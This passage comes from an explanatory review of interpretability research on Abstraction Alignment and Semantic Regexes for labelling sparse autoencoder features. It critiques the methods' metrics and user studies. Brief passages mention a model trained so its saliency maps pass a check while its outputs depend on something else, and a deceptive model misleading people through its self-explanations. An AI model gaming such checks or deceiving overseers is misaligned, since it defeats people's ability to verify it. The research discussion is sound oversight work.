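Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small image model trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset that sorts tiny photos into 100 classes and groups those classes into 20 categories of five. The model was 67.7% accurate. In nearly half of its decisions, it was confident in one class or its confusion stayed within one category. These decisions included only 18% of its mistakes, so most mistakes were not harmless mix-ups between similar things. In almost a quarter of decisions, the model spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts, and these decisions included half of the mistakes.

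These figures imply that the model was wrong in about one in eight decisions in the first group and about half of the rest. Some of this difference may reflect the model's confidence rather than the graph, because the first group includes every decision in which the model was confident in a single class, and confident predictions tend to be right anyway. A fairer test would be whether the graph can be used to find errors that can't be found from the model's confidence alone.

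The category "people" resolved 74% of the model's uncertainty about photos of babies, boys, girls, men and women. Any grouping resolves some uncertainty, so this figure should be compared with a baseline. If a model split its probability evenly between two classes, a random grouping into fives would put both in the same group only 4 times in 99. If it spread its probability evenly over all 100 classes, any such grouping would resolve 35%. The result for "people" is well above both. Categories such as "medium mammals" and "vehicles 2" resolved much less. "Vehicles 2" exists only because the makers of CIFAR-100 wanted exactly five classes in every category.

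### Language models and medical records

Three language-model researchers used the method to study how specific a model's answers are. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all now very old. The graph came from WordNet, a large database of English words. When asked the profession of the musician Push Button, one model wrongly gave "photographer" a higher probability than "composer", but all its probability was on kinds of artist. A standard test would have counted this only as an error.

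The team also measured how often a model preferred a correct answer, however general, to a wrong answer of the same type. For professions, the larger version of BERT did so only about 1% of the time. That figure probably understates the model's ability, because the measure compares the most likely correct answer with the most likely wrong one, and there are far more wrong professions than right ones.

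In the last case study, the team compared a dataset, not a model, with the graph. Four medical coding specialists examined hospital records that staff had labelled with codes from ICD-9, an older version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They found too many "unspecified" codes, which a model trained on the records might learn to overuse. They also found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so such a model might do badly in a maternity clinic.

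The overuse of "unspecified" codes was partly a fault of ICD-9, and the WHO made the codes more specific in the next version. The comparison helped people understand the standard as well as the data.

### Whose concepts are the standard?

For one CIFAR-100 photo, the model split its probability 60/20/20 among shark, whale and dolphin. Most people would find that confusion reasonable, but the graph puts sharks under "fish" and the other two under "aquatic mammals". If shark had the 60%, the split one level up is 60/40, and the entropy falls only from 0.95 to 0.67 nats. If the graph instead grouped all three under "large sea animals", the entropy would fall to 0. Changing the graph would therefore raise the share of uncertainty resolved from 29% to 100%, even though the model's output stayed the same.

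Boggust and colleagues accept this and say the right graph depends on the purpose. A zoologist needs the biological categories, while someone who only wants to sort photos by appearance could use a visual graph. This is reasonable, but an analyst who gets a poor score can always change the graph instead of the model. The score is most convincing when the analyst chooses the graph before seeing the results.

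They note in their discussion that graphs exist mainly in fields with formal, agreed knowledge, such as medicine and linguistics. Even so, doctors differ in how they group diseases, and much of what people know is hard to put into a hierarchy. A measure that rewards agreement with the official version may therefore favour the views of whoever wrote it. The evaluation with experts was also exploratory, with only seven participants and no comparison with other methods.

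Later work has addressed some of these limits. *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (2026) counts severe errors, in which a model's answer falls in the wrong branch of a medical hierarchy, regardless of the model's confidence. Training that took the hierarchy into account cut these errors to below 2%. *Abstraction Alignment* uses a model's outputs as a stand-in for its internal representations, which other researchers have examined directly. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that vision models' representations don't capture all the levels of human concepts. *Spectral Stratification of Semantic Abstraction in Vision-Language Models* finds broad concepts and fine distinctions in different parts of such representations. These studies still need people to supply the hierarchy.

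### What the scores can tell us about safety

Both scores can reveal that a model is unreliable. A hospital that used the melanoma model, for example, might have sent people with cancer home. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses similar measures to check whether a model's saliency maps fall within regions that experts marked as diseased.

Measures of agreement between human and model reasoning provide almost no evidence about a system's goals, because they measure only which parts of an input mattered or which concepts a model confuses. For example, a face-recognition system used by secret police could get a perfect overlap score.

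Bang and colleagues suggest that developers might train models to score well. This could make a model rely on better evidence, but it also risks producing a model whose saliency maps fall inside the box while its outputs still depend on something else. The score could then no longer serve as an independent check.

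## How should a language model's internal features be described to people?

*Shared Interest* and *Abstraction Alignment* work from a model's inputs and outputs. *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust's most recent paper, is about how to describe the patterns inside a language model in words that people can use.

### From activity to English labels

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, turns each word it reads into a list of 768 numbers, which every layer of the model updates. Anthropic (2023) argued that finding out what each neuron, or individual computing unit, responds to is a poor way to understand a model, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept across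 many neurons that also represent other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the list of 768 numbers, $x$, into a much longer list, $c$, and then rebuilds $x$ from $c$. The longer list has 24,576 entries in the version that Boggust and colleagues used for GPT-2 Small. In the standard design, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, training minimises

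$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |c_j|, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j c_j d_j$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$. The second penalizes the entries of $c$, which pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given word. Each entry $c_j$ measures how strongly one model feature, the direction $d_j$, is present in the model's activity. If one entry is high when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and zero otherwise, researchers have found a model feature for the bridge.

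The autoencoder numbers these directions but doesn't name them. Researchers used to name them by reading the passages that activated each one, but GPT-2 Small alone has about 320,000 across its layers, so they now mostly use another language model, called the "explainer". Their software collects the passages that activated a direction most strongly and highlights the words that triggered it. The explainer then describes what the passages have in common. At the prices Boggust and colleagues paid, describing all 320,000 directions with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $65.

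Automatic labels take little effort to produce but are often poor. One model feature responded to the number 54, and its label was "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", followed by a remark about events. Two model features in different layers both responded to the word "Advertisement", but one label mentioned the word and the other mentioned "advertisement markers", so a reader could easily miss that the features were duplicates. Labels can also be wrong. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model feature that seems to respond to verbs whose object is a body part, but its automatic label missed this pattern.

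### A small language for patterns

Boggust and colleagues manually examined thousands of model features on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues them. They added a component to their language whenever a pattern kept recurring, and stopped when they could describe every feature they had examined. The language resembles the regular expressions that programmers use to search text, except that it can also refer to meanings.

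| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol: an exact string | `[:symbol running:]` | "running" |
| Lexeme: any form of a word | `[:lexeme run:]` | "ran", "running" |
| Field: words related in meaning | `[:field run:]` | "jog", "sprint" |
| Context: a topic the text must have | `@{:context political:}([:lexeme run:])` | "ran for office", but not "I run marathons" |
| Composition: one component after another | `[:symbol run:][:lexeme fast:]` | "run fast", "run faster" |
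| Optional marker: a part that may be missing | `[:lexeme run:][:symbol very:]?[:symbol fast:]` | "running fast", "run very fast" |

Composition can also offer alternatives, with a vertical bar that means "or".

For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a time followed immediately by the exact string "p.m.", such as "4 p.m." or "7:30 p.m." It doesn't match "4 a.m.", which has the wrong string, or "eight in the evening", which has the right meaning but no "p.m." It also doesn't match "the p.m. shift", because no time comes before "p.m." It's unclear whether it matches "4 P.M.", because Boggust and colleagues kept the language small by leaving open whether a symbol covers variants such as capitals. As a result, the explainer sometimes writes only `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes adds "Fruit" as an alternative.

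### Tests against English labels

The team compared semantic regexes with two established ways of producing English labels. The older one, token-act-pair, gives the explainer five passages with a number beside every word. The newer one, max-acts, gives it 20 passages with the strongest words highlighted. The team tested 100 features per layer from each of three sets, one from GPT-2 Small and two from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

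Semantic regexes were shorter, with a median of 41 characters, against 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. They were also more consistent. When the team described the same feature repeatedly from different samples of its passages, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time and the token-act-pair labels 12.2%, while the max-acts labels never were. Counting only identical labels favours a formal language, since English sentences can mean the same thing in different words, but it is a fair test of how well labels work for finding duplicates automatically.

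The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. The team used GPT-4o-mini both to write the explanations and to compute six scores for them. The table gives the average scores for GPT-2 Small. Its last column shows where semantic regexes passed the paper's statistical test of being no worse than English, with a margin of 5%.

| Score | What it measures | Semantic regex | max-acts | token-act-pair | Passed on |
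|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written from the description activates the model feature | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 | All three sets |
| Detection | Whether the evaluator can use the description to tell activating passages from random ones | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | GPT-2 Small |
| Fuzzing | The same, judged on the highlighted words | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 | None |
| Responsiveness | How well the evaluator's matches rank activating passages above random ones | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 | Larger Gemma set |
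| Purity | How few random passages are among the matches | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 | None |
| Faithfulness | Whether the description fits what the model writes when researchers amplify the model feature | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 | None |

That is five passes out of 18. The detection pass must have been narrow, because the rounded averages differ by the full margin. Across the three sets, max-acts had the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. It led by 3 to 9 points on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness, and by 11 to 19 points on purity and faithfulness. Boggust and colleagues summarise this as matching the accuracy of natural language. That is right for clarity but overstates the results on the other measures.

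Semantic regexes did better against token-act-pair. They won on clarity in all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness in two of them. When the team repeated part of the test with the more capable GPT-4o, semantic regexes kept only their advantage on clarity. Token-act-pair averaged slightly higher on detection (0.83 to 0.82) and fuzzing (0.82 to 0.81), and clearly higher on responsiveness (0.90 to 0.84). These averages seem to contradict the team's report that the relative results stayed the same.

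Some of the shortfall may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It was trained on vast amounts of English but was given only a short definition of semantic regexes and a few examples, and the team saw it make grammatical mistakes in the language. A model trained on semantic regexes might score them higher, but nobody has yet shown this.

The formal structure also makes it possible to count a description's components, which is difficult with English labels. The team did this for 1,000 model features per layer and found that descriptions grow longer and more abstract deeper in the model, with fewer lexemes and more fields. Earlier researchers had found the same trend by other methods, so the result is a useful check on the language. The analysis also continues the interest in levels of abstraction from *Abstraction Alignment*.

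### What people could do with the descriptions

The team also tested the descriptions on 24 AI experts from within its own organisation (the project page notes that Boggust did the work at Apple). Each expert saw six model features from GPT-2 Small, three described by semantic regexes and three by max-acts labels. For each one, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss, a phrase that almost fits the description but should not activate it. The team ran the phrases through GPT-2 Small and computed

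$$\text{score} = \max(a_1, a_2, a_3) - a_{\text{miss}}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the response to a phrase. A high score means that the person understood where the pattern stops as well as what it includes.

On 9 of the 12 model features in the study, people scored at least as well with the semantic regex as with the English label. Extra detail in the English labels misled some of them. For example, one model feature responded to forms of "expected to", and its English label included the detail that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore gave, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who did not know the meaning of "expected to", but it strongly activated the feature because it contains the phrase. Another English label described times in "the 'p.m.' format". One reader took this to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m.", while everyone who saw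 the semantic regex included it.

The English descriptions did clearly better on two features, where the semantic regex was correct but too brief. One of these features responded to days of the week inside full sentences. People who saw `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label mentioned days "indicating specific events", which led people to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly.

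Nine out of 12 is weak evidence at best. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 12 tosses about 7% of the time, and the nine here include ties. Boggust and colleagues present the study as qualitative, which suits its size. They also hand-picked the 12 model features from those for which both descriptions were accurate, while someone browsing thousands of labels can't assume that the labels are accurate.

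A bigger gap in the design is that the study cannot separate the effect of the formal language from the effect of its brevity. The English labels came from max-acts, the wordier method, and the mistakes the paper describes came largely from the extra words. A plain label such as "forms of 'expected to'" might have done just as well. Including token-act-pair, whose labels are nearly as short as semantic regexes, would have helped settle this.

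In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Boggust and colleagues say that people "easily adopt" structured descriptions, although earlier researchers expected people to need special training. Participants managed with a short introduction and one example, and they asked more questions about the English labels than about the structured descriptions. But the participants work with language models for a living and had probably seen regular expressions before. People without that background, such as hospital administrators, might find the brackets harder to read.

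The language has its own limits. `[:field musician:]` described a feature that responded to famous names such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would expect the feature to respond to "guitarist" too. When a feature mixes unrelated concepts, its semantic regex becomes a long string of alternatives that explains little. It is also unclear how well the language would work for today's frontier models, which are far larger than GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B and may represent ideas that don't fit into a few components.

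### Whose needs do the scores reflect?

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust argued for judging methods by what their users want to do. *Semantic Regexes* begins with general-purpose scores and turns to users near the end. The two papers differ less than this order suggests, because "faithfulness", one of those scores, names a specific test, not an overall standard. Boggust and colleagues also ask in their discussion whether automated evaluations reflect "the needs and abilities of human interpreters".

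Their own results give some reason to doubt it. Max-acts gets better automated scores almost everywhere, while people did at least as well with semantic regexes on most of the model features they saw. The two tests used different samples, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a language model can ignore a superfluous clause that confuses a person, and an evaluator that does so will score wordy labels too highly.

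*RouterInterp* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In its blind test, two people and a language model judged whether 150 short texts fitted a description, and the model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. This supports using a model to decide whether a text fits a description, but it doesn't show that the description helps a person predict what else will fit, which is what Boggust's participants had to do.

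Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model explain itself in conversation, keeping track of what the person knows and offering clarifications without being asked. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals and produce a fixed result. A semantic regex is fixed in this way, but in a conversation, someone puzzled by `[:field musician:]` could ask whether guitarists count.

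The model's answer might be false. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is supposed to be teaching. They therefore consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's internals during the conversation and checking its explanations against what happens. The case for inspecting a model's internals has since grown stronger. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

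Conversations are also hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change the explanation. One measure Kim and colleagues propose is whether the person can afterwards predict how the model will treat new examples. Boggust's participants did a similar task, so researchers could use this measure to compare a conversation with a semantic regex on the same model features.

### Neurons again

Work from late 2026 reopened the question of what needs describing. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (each neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of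 sampled cases. If these findings hold up, researchers may often be able to skip the autoencoder and describe neurons directly. Semantic regexes could describe neurons too, since they need only a set of activating passages.

Shone and Dunlap also found a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated cases, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. A semantic regex could also miss this, because it describes the text that activates a feature but not the feature's effect on the model's next words. This may partly explain the low faithfulness scores, which depend on what the model writes. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future languages could be designed for particular tasks, such as separating what activates a feature from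 what it causes.
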